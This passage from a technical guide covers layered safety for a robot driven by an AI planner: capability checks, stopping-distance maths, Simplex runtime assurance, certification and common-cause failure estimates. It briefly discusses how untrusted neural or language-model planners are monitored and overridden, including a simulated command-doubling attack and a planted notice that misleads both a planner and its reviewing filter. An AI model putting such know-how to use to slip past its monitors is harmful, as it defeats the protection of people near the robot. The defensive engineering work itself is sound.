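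An approval should apply to one action under one version of the mission, so that permission to enter one restricted room doesn't extend to others. An approval also cannot add anything to the mission, because the check tests whether the mission permits the action before it looks at approvals. A supervisor who agrees that the package should go to Station 103 therefore still needs a new order.

### Four other ways to build the check

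AuthGuard-R ties permission to a signed order for one task. Other designs tie it to something else, and each has its own strengths.

ROSClaw's allowlist is the simplest of these checks. Its developers took 10 to 15 minutes to update the configuration and the list for a new robot, and the list blocks whole categories of action, such as changing settings. This may be enough for a research robot in a fenced area. But the check covers only the interface and the speed, so a planner that is allowed to set navigation goals can set one at Station 103.

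*Harnessing Embodied Agents* splits the check in two. Capability admission tests whether the ability exists, whether it is registered for this environment and whether the request has the necessary permissions. A policy guard then checks details such as force, speed, forbidden places and the number of retries. The rules depend on an environment profile, so a robot might grasp objects freely in simulation, more gently on real hardware, and only with approval when people are nearby. This suits an organisation that runs many robots in different places and wants to maintain one set of rules. However, these are standing rules, so they would block the drive to Station 103 only if one of them forbade it.

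In SafeGate, Obi and colleagues start from hazards. A language model examines a command at three levels (the task itself, the surroundings and the person served) for four types of hazard: physical, psychological, operational, and harm that arises from the result. Software matches each hazard it reports to a template written by people and combines the templates into a task safety contract. The contract has three parts:

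- Invariants must be true throughout the task.
- Guards must be true just before a particular action.
- Abort conditions must never become true, and stop the task if they do.

For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", an invariant might require the cup to stay upright, a guard might require an adult to be present before the handover, and an abort condition might be a child running towards the robot. A constraint solver first tests each predicted state in the plan against the contract. A monitor repeats the tests while the robot acts.

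This can prevent harm that nobody would think to mention in an order. But if the language model misses a hazard at the start, the contract will not cover it. SafeGate also does not consider who gave the command, so it would allow a safe drive to Station 103 no matter who ordered it.

LAP sorts an instrument's abilities into four hazard classes, which determine whether an action needs a single-use confirmation. Emergency stops are always available, and routine work needs no confirmation. Costly or irreversible work needs a confirmation or a standing permission. Hazardous work, such as using a laser, needs a confirmation signed by a human safety authority, and the instrument must report that its interlocks are in order.

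The confirmation lists the task, the instrument and the ability, and contains a hash of the exact parameters. Before calculating the hash, the software converts all units to a standard form and sorts the parameters, so that the same request always produces the same hash. If someone approves heating a sample to 100 °C and the agent then asks for 110 °C, the hashes differ and the instrument rejects the request. Each confirmation also has a unique number, which the instrument records after use so that it can reject any attempt to reuse the confirmation.

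This is the tightest control of the four, and it suits rare, serious actions. LAP is a specification with no working implementation so far. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the approver signs without reading, and that people tire of requests when they receive many. They therefore propose showing the approver the actual values instead of just a hash, and using standing permissions for frequent work.

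| Design | Permission depends on | Best suited to | Blocks the drive to Station 103? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface allowlist | The interface and the speed | Research robots in closed areas | No |
| Admission and policy guard | The ability, its parameters and the environment | Fleets working in varied places | Only if a standing rule forbids it |
| Task safety contract | The hazards found in the command | Homes and care settings | No |
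| One-use confirmation | One exact action | Rare, serious actions | Only if driving needs a confirmation |

A hospital robot could combine several of these designs. An allowlist would remove the interfaces that no delivery needs, and a signed order would cover each trip. A one-use confirmation would make sense for opening a compartment with controlled drugs. Its hash should cover the package and the compartment but not the robot's exact position, because a few millimetres of drift would otherwise invalidate the confirmation. A hazard contract could filter commands that staff give in their own words.

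### Errors that let a forbidden action through

A capability check can work as designed and still permit an unwanted action, probably most often because a grant is too broad. "Ground floor" is quicker to specify than a corridor and two desks, but it also covers every private office on that floor. The missing battery condition in AuthGuard-R's early test, described above, was an error of this type. To find these errors, a designer can take a typical order and propose actions that each differ from it in one field, such as another package, the room next door or the camera switched on. If the check permits one of these actions, the field that was changed needs narrowing. Blank fields need particular care, because software may interpret an empty list of regions as "anywhere" when it has to mean "nowhere".

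Even with a well-written grant, a parser error can let through an action that the grant doesn't permit. Suppose the planner can send either a navigation goal or a raw wheel speed, and the parser records both as "drive to Station 101". The check approves the drive, but the motor controller receives the wheel speed, which could take the robot somewhere else. The best protection is to discard the planner's original command after the check and generate a new one from the approved action. If the parser misreads the planner's command, the robot may still do the wrong thing, but only something the order permits.

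Planners also tend to fill in missing details. Told to take a package to "the office", a language model will often pick a likely office instead of asking which one is meant. LAP handles this better. If an agent asks an X-ray instrument to "scan this sample", the instrument's software replies with questions about the start angle, end angle and step size. When the software chooses a value, such as 0.01 degrees for a "fine" step, it lists the choice as an assumption. LAP lets the agent answer the questions, which is reasonable for a step size. For a robot's destination or package, the operator must answer, because otherwise the planner is still filling in the missing field.

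The last error is letting a robot accept an order meant for another robot. Two robots may both have an action called "move object", although one is a small cart and the other an industrial arm that can lift a person. Naming the robot in the order helps only if the robot checks that name against an identity stored in its own protected hardware, because an attacker can change the robot's name on the network. If the identity is stored in an ordinary file, copying one robot's software onto another can accidentally give both the same identity. Separate used-order registries on each robot don't prevent this error, because the second robot has no record that the first has already carried out the order.

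## Building the local safety controller

Even when an order names the right robot, package and station, the robot can hit someone on the way. The local safety controller, which supplies $L$ in the combination rule, is the only layer that reacts to what is physically in front of the robot.

The local safety controller belongs directly before the motors, because any software placed after it could turn a safe command into a dangerous one. Kim and colleagues arrange their guardrails in the same order. A decision gate screens the plan and sends a bad one back for replanning. Further down, an action gate checks each motor command and can apply a last-resort filter.

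The controller must also keep working when the network fails. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 1.2 m during a one-second Wi-Fi dropout, which is more than its stopping distance. The controller can still use outside signals, such as those from a camera covering a blind corner, as long as the robot behaves more cautiously when it loses them.

The controller needs its own measurements because it would otherwise inherit the planner's mistakes. In Or's warehouse example, the map is out of date and omits a pallet, so the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. The instruction, "move to the target pallet", is harmless and passes a check on its meaning. The low-level controller may then accept the speed because it uses the same map. No component has crashed or reported an error, but the robot drives into the unmapped pallet. A scanner wired to the safety controller could have detected it.

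### Stop functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motor power. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes how the company's arms use them:

| Stop category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Use on these arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | A fault, or a safety limit exceeded |
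| 1 | The arm brakes under control, then power goes off | Off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm brakes under control and holds its position | On | Protective stop |

A category 0 stop gives the least control over where the machine ends up. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path.

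A wheeled robot can roll much further when its motors lose power than when it brakes. Many motor drives offer a function called Safe Torque Off, which stops the drive from producing any turning force. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the drive then coasts, and that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. If rolling friction alone slows the delivery robot at 0.2 m/s², it coasts 3.6 m from 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.45 m under its normal braking of 1.6 m/s². On a ramp it may not stop at all. A robot that relies on cutting the power to stop therefore needs brakes that engage automatically when the power is cut.

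An emergency stop is triggered by a person. On an ABB arm, it takes precedence over all other controls, removes the drive power and stays active until someone resets it by hand. Sensors trigger a protective stop, for example when a laser scanner detects a person too close to the machine. According to the OPC Foundation, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required every industrial robot to have at least one protective stop to which an integrator could connect such devices.

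Patients will trigger the hospital robot's protective stop many times a day, so category 2 suits it better than a stop that staff have to reset. Universal Robots lets its arms resume automatically or only after a manual reset. In a layered veto, automatic resumption should only return $L$ to 1. (For some machines, stopping midway creates risks of its own, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out.)

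### The stopping-distance check

The 0.95 m that Or's warehouse robot needs to stop is the sum of three parts:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = 1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 \text{ m}$$

The robot travels 0.30 m before the brakes act and 0.45 m while braking. With a 0.20 m safety margin, it needs 0.95 m of clearance, so the controller refuses the action if only 0.8 m is available.

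The controller subtracts the measurement uncertainty from the measured clearance so that the robot can rely on the result. If the scanner reads 1.0 m but could be wrong by 0.2 m, the check uses 0.8 m. More generally, the controller should permit an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the measurements. A dirty scanner window therefore slows the robot even in an empty corridor, because it increases the uncertainty.

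The braking figure is probably the easiest to get wrong. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the robot needs 1.40 m to stop instead of 0.95 m. The designer should measure braking with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor the robot will use. The delay has to cover everything from the scan to the moment the brakes grip. A scanner that takes ten readings a second can add 0.1 s by itself, which adds 12 cm to the stopping distance at this speed.

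### Keeping a distance from people, and limiting contact

The 0.95 m is only enough if the obstacle stays where it is. For people, robot standards use speed and separation monitoring, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance from the operator. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula for that distance from the specification ISO/TS 15066:

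$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is the robot's travel before it reacts, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Or's formula covers the robot's own travel and puts everything else into the margin, so it has no term for a moving person. The delivery robot takes 0.25 s to react and 0.75 s to brake. In that one second, somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the usual figure in these standards, covers 1.6 m. The robot then needs 2.55 m, nearly three times the distance it needs for a parked bed. According to Motion and Mechatronics, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which sets distances for scanners, light curtains and similar devices, now also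 covers separation distances that change as things move.

A robot that kept 2.55 m away from everybody would be stationary for most of the day in a hospital corridor. The usual alternative is power and force limiting, in which the robot moves slowly near people and any contact is kept harmless. ISO/TS 15066 has an annex of pain thresholds for this method. Universal Robots' arms make a protective stop if they exceed a force limit. The method suits light arms better than a loaded medicine cart, which can crush a foot at walking pace without meeting much resistance.

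The same arms have configurable limits on joint positions, speed, momentum and power, and up to eight planes that mark the edges of the permitted workspace. They also limit the time and distance the arm needs to stop, so an integrator can put a guaranteed value of $S_s$ into the formula rather than an estimate. Most of the limits come in two sets, normal and reduced, and a safety input switches between them. A scanner can therefore put the arm into reduced mode when someone approaches and stop it only if they come closer.

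### Refusing, slowing down or switching over

So far the controller has acted as a gate that either permits or refuses each command. A gate is easy to verify because it makes one comparison, but it also stops the robot in many situations where slowing down a little would be enough.

A filter replaces the command with the nearest one that is safe. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the fastest permitted speed at a clearance $d$:

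$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2(d-m)}{a}} - \tau\right)$$

With 0.8 m of clearance, this is $1.6\,(\sqrt{0.0625 + 0.75} - 0.25)$, or about 1.04 m/s. The filter would reduce the proposed 1.2 m/s by 13%, whereas the gate would refuse it. The table applies the same calculation to other clearances, caps the results at the order's limit of 1.2 m/s, and adds the case of a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

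| Reliable clearance | Fastest speed, fixed obstacle | Fastest speed, approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 m | 1.20 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| 0.95 m | 1.20 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 1.04 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.80 m/s | 0 |
| 0.40 m | 0.49 m/s | 0 |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 |

The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer, so 1.04 m/s is only the initial limit. The calculation also assumes that the robot has not yet reached the higher speed. If it is already moving at 1.2 m/s when a bed rolls out 0.8 m ahead, it will travel 0.75 m before it stops, even with full braking, so the filter must brake as hard as it can instead of easing off to 1.04 m/s.

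Control barrier functions are a general way to build such a filter. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's state $s$ that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. The filter then allows only commands $a$ that satisfy:

$$\dot{h}(s,a) + \alpha(h(s)) \geq 0$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The nearer the robot is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach, and it must not cross the edge. For example, let $h$ be the clearance $d$ minus the 0.2 m margin, and let $\alpha(h)$ be $h$ per second. The speed limit is then $d - 0.2$, which gives 0.6 m/s at a clearance of 0.8 m. This is more cautious than 1.04 m/s, but this simple version assumes that the robot reaches a commanded speed instantly. A designer who wants to use more of the available space has to build the delay and the braking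 limit into $h$.

A filter's limits can be easy to miss in the mathematics. A barrier function does not establish whether the state estimate is valid or whether the site's rules permit the action, as Or points out. Kim and colleagues add that filters need a predefined unsafe region and a sufficiently accurate model of how the robot moves. Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint, so the controller needs a simple stop as a fallback. A filter that can alter the route as well as the speed must also report its changes to the other layers.

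The third design switches control to a simpler program. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to 1990s work on safely testing new controllers on critical equipment. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple one that they can analyse, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the motors. Runtime assurance is the broader term for designs that monitor an untrusted component and fall back on a trusted one.

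Deciding when to switch is the hard part. The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still recover, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. The simple controller also issues its own commands. It can brake without permission, but it needs permission for any steering, just as a filter does when it alters the route.

A speed filter with a protective stop as backup is likely to be enough for a four-wheeled delivery robot, because the robot is stable when it stands still. Simplex is more useful for machines that have to keep balancing or flying.

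### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems, each on a single chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into two isolated parts. One part runs Linux and a neural network, which the designers treat as untrustworthy. The other reads the safety-relevant sensors, drives the motors and runs both the monitor and the simple controller. The neural network has no direct access to the motors, so it can only send suggestions.

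The pendulum was a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which the motor has to keep balanced upright. Nesti and colleagues first estimated the region of states from which the simple controller can restore balance. They then defined an index of instability:

$$I = \mathbf{x}^T P\, \mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the angles and angular speeds, and the matrix $P$ describes the shape of the region. The value of $I$ is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor checks $I$ every 2 ms and switches to the simple controller when $I$ reaches 1. It returns control to the neural network only once $I$ falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. After a hard push, the neural network began to lose control of the pendulum, and the simple controller brought it back.

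The control loop runs every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the neural network took 3.98 ms, so a larger network would not fit. A missed deadline need not be dangerous, because the monitor also checks for late outputs. However, one bad command could in principle push the rod beyond recovery before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the next state. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out to save computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

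The rover is closer to a hospital robot. It drove along a 20 m course through laboratory corridors, steered by a neural network that used a laser scanner. The safety side defined three zones around the rover. In the outer zone it limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, in the middle zone to 1 m/s, and in the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The tests went as follows:

- Driven straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover stopped without hitting it.
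- When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety side triggered a stop within one 100 ms scanner cycle.
- In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved between the walls but finished the course, with the zones holding its speed down.

These results support the basic idea less strongly than they might seem to. The attack only multiplied the network's output, and Nesti and colleagues concede that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack. Nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. The team deliberately kept the side zones small because larger ones would have kept stopping the rover in a corridor two metres wide. They accepted the small zones partly because the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s. The protection therefore depended on a limit in the component it was supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit.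 The rover didn't hit anything, but a designer should size the side zones for the motors' top speed.

The safety side of the rover also ran a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux with ROS 2, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so a performance level could not be claimed for the prototype. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

### A separate controller or a shared computer

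The traditional choice is a separate safety controller with its own power supply, inputs and outputs, so the stop still works if the planner's computer crashes, overheats or an intruder takes it over. The controller normally has two channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function. Universal Robots builds a controller of this kind into every arm.

Nesti and colleagues argue that a second computer is a poor fit for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. A hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware has little code, so an attacker has fewer ways in, and it can reserve processors, memory and ports for the safety side. However, they also report that the work needs specialist knowledge, that the rover's safety side took two of the four processor cores, and that they went through several rounds of assigning devices before the system worked.

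NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer module for robots is an intermediate option. It has a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. NVIDIA describes it as SIL 3 capable, meaning a manufacturer could use it in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the design qualifies. A hypervisor can also divide the main processors between Linux and QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products.

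If the planner and the safety controller share a chip, the designer has to show that nothing on the planner's side can control the motors directly, overwrite the safety controller's memory or delay its checks. A failed power supply or an overheated chip will still disable both. That is tolerable only if the brakes engage when the chip shuts down, and if a device outside the chip detects when the chip has frozen with the motors running.

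A delivery robot has room for a separate safety controller, which is probably cheaper than sharing hardware once the cost of proving isolation is included. A small drone may have to share hardware.

### What a certified stop function covers

A certificate for a stop function covers less than buyers often assume. For Universal Robots' arms, TÜV Rheinland has certified that the safety functions meet PL d with the two-channel structure. For a protective stop, this means the arm will very reliably stop when a signal arrives at the safety input. The certificate doesn't cover whether the scanner detects the person or is far enough away, or whether the gripper is sharp. The integrator is responsible for these in the risk assessment of the complete installation. An assessor should also check which edition of a standard the certificate names. The current arms are certified to the 2011 edition of ISO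 10218-1, and Universal Robots is aiming for the 2025 edition by January 2027.

Now suppose a neural network detects people in a camera image and sends the signal to that certified input. The stop is as reliable as before, but the complete function can be no more reliable than the network. If the robot meets 20 people an hour and the network fails to detect one in 10,000 of them, it misses somebody every 500 hours on average. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so this rate is 2,000 times the limit. Not every missed person gets hit, but the standards don't allow credit for people moving out of the way.

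Duplicating the channel helps much less with these misses than with hardware faults such as a failed relay, because a second camera with the same network will tend to miss the same person in an unusual coat. This is why the safety side of Nesti and colleagues' rover uses only the laser scanner and leaves the camera to the untrusted side. A laser scanner measures distance directly, and there are certified scanners that need no learned software.

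The most important distinction is whether the camera network can only add stops or can also remove them. If a conventional scanner protects people and the network can only add stops, a person the network misses is no worse off than without it. In NVIDIA's example of autonomous forklifts loading trailers, the network can also remove stops. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly detect cargo and walls as obstacles and keep stopping it. Cameras in the building therefore monitor the loading area, and an AI system tracks the people there. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, logic on the safety island temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. It switches the system back on as soon as a worker enters the area.

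The AI is then part of the safety function, because if it misses the worker, the onboard protection stays off. NVIDIA adds a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and restores the onboard protection when it finds any of these. This covers problems such as steam and broken lights, but the network can also miss a person in a clear, ordinary image, which the monitor would not flag. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. An assessor of a real installation would still need evidence of how often the network misses people at that site, which the processor's rating doesn't provide.

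### Standards for AI in safety functions

Designers who want to put AI inside a safety function have guidance but no finished standard. The main document is *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that contains no requirements for a product to meet. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A layered veto with a conventional local safety controller falls into the second category.

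A follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, is due to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for its first part from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional-safety standards. A further part contains worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development.

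The hydrogen study shows how to apply the guidance. The designer first assigns the AI one of six usage levels, from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and isolated well enough to have no effect on it. The designer then assigns a technology class. Engineers can develop and review class I systems fully with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A language model would presumably be class III.

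The system in the study predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. Its designers chose level D and left the emergency shutdown to an independent, conventional safety controller. A robot designer can do the same and use any planner, as long as the protective stop does not depend on it.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI models in a car, while the established standard, ISO 26262, still covers the conventional parts and the vehicle function as a whole. An assessor therefore knows which rules apply to which component. Robot builders don't yet have an equivalent division of standards.

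*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a way to certify AI under the car standards. It pairs an AI component responsible for a function at ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified safe state. This looks too lenient. ISO 26262 lets a designer split an ASIL D requirement between two independent ASIL B components, but then the AI must reach ASIL B too, and nobody knows how to show that it does. If the safety case doesn't rely on the AI, the monitor must meet ASIL D alone. By the same reasoning, if a hospital robot's pedestrian stop must meet PL d, its scanner, controller and brakes must reach PL d without relying on the planner.

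## Calculating the protection that the layers give together

Once the layers exist, a designer can estimate how often a hazardous action would get past all of those that could stop it. The simplest method multiplies their probabilities of failure on demand. If two layers each miss one demand in ten, and the misses of one have nothing to do with the misses of the other, both miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

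or one demand in 100, which is a risk reduction factor of 100. (A factor of 10 per layer is the most that process-plant rules would allow for ordinary software.)

The layers' miss probabilities can be multiplied only if each layer can act on the hazard and the layers miss independently. Robot layers often share sensors, computers and data, and a modest amount of sharing removes most of the benefit of using several layers.

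### Two layers and one position estimate

Suppose the delivery robot's maker gives the platform a geofence, which is a software boundary around rooms that the robot must never enter. Two layers now protect a private office. The geofence blocks entry, and the capability check refuses it because the order does not include the office. Both layers take the robot's position from the navigation software. Each layer misses one demand in ten, and a wrong position estimate causes half of those misses.

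Let $s$ be the chance that the estimate is wrong in a way that defeats both layers. Let $r$ be the chance that, when the estimate is right, a layer misses for a reason specific to that layer.

1. Half of each layer's misses come from the estimate, so $s = 0.05$.
2. The other half happen in the 95% of demands where the estimate is right, so $0.95\,r = 0.05$ and $r = 0.0526$.
3. Both layers miss if the estimate is wrong, or if it is right and each layer fails for its own reason:

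$$s + (1-s)\,r^2 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0526^2 = 0.0526$$

The pair misses about 5.3% of demands, a factor of 19 instead of 100. Adding the second layer has not quite doubled the protection that the first gave alone. The same calculation for other amounts of sharing gives the following:

| Share of each layer's misses caused by the estimate | Both layers miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
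| 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 55 |
| 25% | 3.1% | 33 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |

Even a 10% share removes nearly half the protection. A designer has to find the actual share by sorting logged misses by cause.

The calculation also helps in choosing between repairs. Removing every fault from both layers except the position errors would raise the factor only from 19 to 20, because wrong position estimates would still make both layers fail on 5% of demands. Halving the position errors would raise it to 36. Giving the capability check its own position source, such as radio tags at the doorways, would return the factor to 100, provided the tags failed no more often than the old estimate and their failures were unrelated to its errors.

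### The beta-factor method

The method above works when the designer can name the shared part. Many common causes are harder to foresee, such as heat, vibration or a mistake in the maintenance instructions. For these, the current edition of IEC 61508-6, published by IEC (2010), has an annex on estimating the effect of common causes on hardware. Its central quantity is the beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its partner. If $\lambda$ is the component's rate of dangerous failures, the model splits it in two:

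$$\lambda = \beta\lambda + (1-\beta)\lambda$$

The beta-factor model divides failures into those that affect both components together and those that affect one at a time. Rahimi and Rausand (2013), in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*, call it the most commonly used model of its kind. At the design stage, engineers find $\beta$ by answering a set of questions about the equipment.

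To turn the rates into a PFD, suppose that faults stay hidden until a test, and that technicians test both components at the same time, at intervals of $\tau$. The chance that a component has failed by time $t$ after a test is about $\lambda t$, which averages $\lambda\tau/2$ over the interval. For a pair, the result is approximately:

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

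The formula has a 3 where multiplying the two averages would give a 4, because both components are most likely to be faulty at the same moment, just before the test. The simple product is therefore too optimistic, even for fully independent components. Testing them alternately, half an interval apart, removes this penalty at no extra cost.

Published values of $\beta$ have tended to be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. The records supported values of 11% to 20%, whereas a 2013 data handbook had assumed 5% to 7% for the equipment. Among shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 hidden dangerous failures belonged to common-cause events. The table applies several values of $\beta$ to a pair of components that each have a PFD of 0.01.

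| $\beta$ | Origin of the value | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No common causes | 0.00013 | 7,500 |
| 2% | Assumption behind the ISO 13849-1 checklist | 0.00033 | 3,050 |
| 5% | Handbook value for shutdown valves | 0.00062 | 1,610 |
| 12% | Field value for the same valves | 0.0013 | 770 |
| 15% | Field value for gas and fire detectors | 0.0016 | 630 |

The values varied widely between installations, and some sites had no common-cause events for certain equipment. Hauge and colleagues also left out logic units, the part of a plant most like a capability check. A robot designer can learn from the study that guesses about $\beta$ tend to be too low, but shouldn't copy its numbers.

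One of their cases supports treating a known shared part separately. During a fire, several emergency valves closed too slowly. They all drew hydraulic power from one unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues write that such a unit should ideally be included separately in the calculation. The robot's position estimate is also a known shared part, and including it in a general $\beta$ of 5% would make the result wrong by a wide margin.

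The method also assumes that the paired components are alike, so that one failure rate describes both, but a geofence and a signed order have little in common. It covers only hardware, and the capability check is nearly all software. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. A well-written check of 10,000 lines would contain 20 to 30 errors. Every copy of the check would have the same errors, so $\beta$ is effectively 100% for them.

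### The points system in ISO 13849-1

Machine builders rarely estimate $\beta$ themselves. ISO 13849-1 provides a checklist of eight measures, each of which scores full points or none. Category 2 (a single channel with testing) and categories 3 and 4 (two channels) need at least 65 points out of 100. The last column below shows the checklist applied to the geofence and the capability check, assuming that two companies wrote them to different designs and that both run on one well-protected computer.

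| Measure | Points | Geofence and capability check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 | 0 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 20 |
| Protection against overload | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 |
| Failure analysis during development | 5 | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintenance staff | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 | 25 |
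| Protection against heat, damp and other conditions | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The pair passes comfortably. In the simplified method for finding a performance level, a pass corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2%, but half of each layer's misses come from the shared position estimate. The failure analysis should reveal this, but it is worth only 5 points, and the pair would pass without them.

This misuses the checklist, which is for the channels inside one piece of safety equipment, such as two scanner inputs to a protective stop. According to DGUV, designers usually assess these measures separately for each subsystem, and the 2023 edition expects a documented engineering assessment of the causes as well as the score. A good score for the local safety controller therefore does not show what that controller shares with the capability check.

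The pass mark also looks generous compared with the Norwegian data. Hauke and colleagues consider a $\beta$ of 2% acceptable but write that a $\beta$ of 10% or more removes nearly all the benefit of redundancy. Every equipment group that Hauge and colleagues studied had a $\beta$ above 10%.

### Shared parts to look for

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a common failure from the coupling factor, the feature that lets the same cause reach several components. Removing either one prevents the joint failure. If a rebuilt corridor makes the navigation software's estimate wrong, the rebuilding is the root cause and the layers' shared use of that estimate is the coupling factor. Since the hospital can't avoid rebuilding corridors, it can remove the coupling factor by giving the second layer a different source for its estimate.

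To find the coupling factors, the designer follows every input of each layer back to its origin and notes where two lines meet. They are likely to meet at one of these:

| Shared part | How one fault gets past several layers | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | The robot is one door away from where both layers place it | A second source, such as doorway tags |
| Clock | A slow clock keeps an expired order valid and makes an old scan look fresh | A separate timer in the local safety controller |
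| Power supply | A voltage dip freezes both layers with "permit" on their outputs | Outputs that fall back to "refuse" unless refreshed |
| Network | News of a cancelled order and of a technician's takeover both fail to arrive | Permissions that lapse without renewal |
| Computer | Faulty memory corrupts both decisions | Separate boards |
| Configuration file | One wrong edit to the map opens the office in both layers | Separate files with separate approvers |
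| Supplier | Both layers contain the same faulty library | Different code for at least one layer |
| Language model | One planted notice misleads the planner and the filter that reviews its plans | A deterministic check |

Only faults that make the layers permit an action count towards the PFD. A complete power cut usually makes both layers refuse, and if the brakes engage without power, the hospital misses a delivery but protection isn't reduced.

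Some sharing between layers is almost impossible to remove. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* names common locations and common people as difficult cases. The robot's layers are all in one chassis, so the same spilled drink may reach all of them. The same technician may also update the map and realign the scanner in one afternoon. Giving one job to a colleague, or doing it on another day, at least prevents one tired person from disabling both layers.

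### Rare demands and constant demands

The product of PFDs suits hazards that arise rarely, because technicians have time to test the layers and repair hidden faults between demands. If the planner makes one proposal every two years to enter the private office, the robot enters it about once in 38 years with the shared position estimate and once in 200 years with independent layers.

For a robot that meets people all day, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD can greatly overestimate how often the robot will fail to stop. Suppose the protective stop develops a hidden dangerous fault once in ten years, and technicians inspect it once a year. Its PFD is then 0.05. If 50 people a day step in front of the robot, there are 18,250 demands a year, and the product is more than 900 failures to stop a year. But the first failure to stop reveals the fault, and the hospital takes the robot out of service.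 The expected rate is therefore about one failure to stop in ten years, the same as the rate at which the fault appears.

This is why machinery standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). PFH once stood for a probability, but according to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 calls it an average frequency.

Layers with a high combined risk reduction factor can still have a high hourly rate of misses. Two independent layers that each miss one person in 100 have a combined factor of 10,000. This is no better than the camera network described earlier, whose hourly rate of misses was 2,000 times the limit for PL d.

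For two channels with hidden faults and frequent demands, the hourly rate is approximately:

$$\text{PFH} \approx \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2\,\tau + \beta\lambda$$

The first term covers a second fault that arrives before a test has found the first, and the second term covers faults that strike both channels at once. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours:

| Time between tests | PFH with $\beta$ = 2% | PFH with $\beta$ = 15% |
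|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
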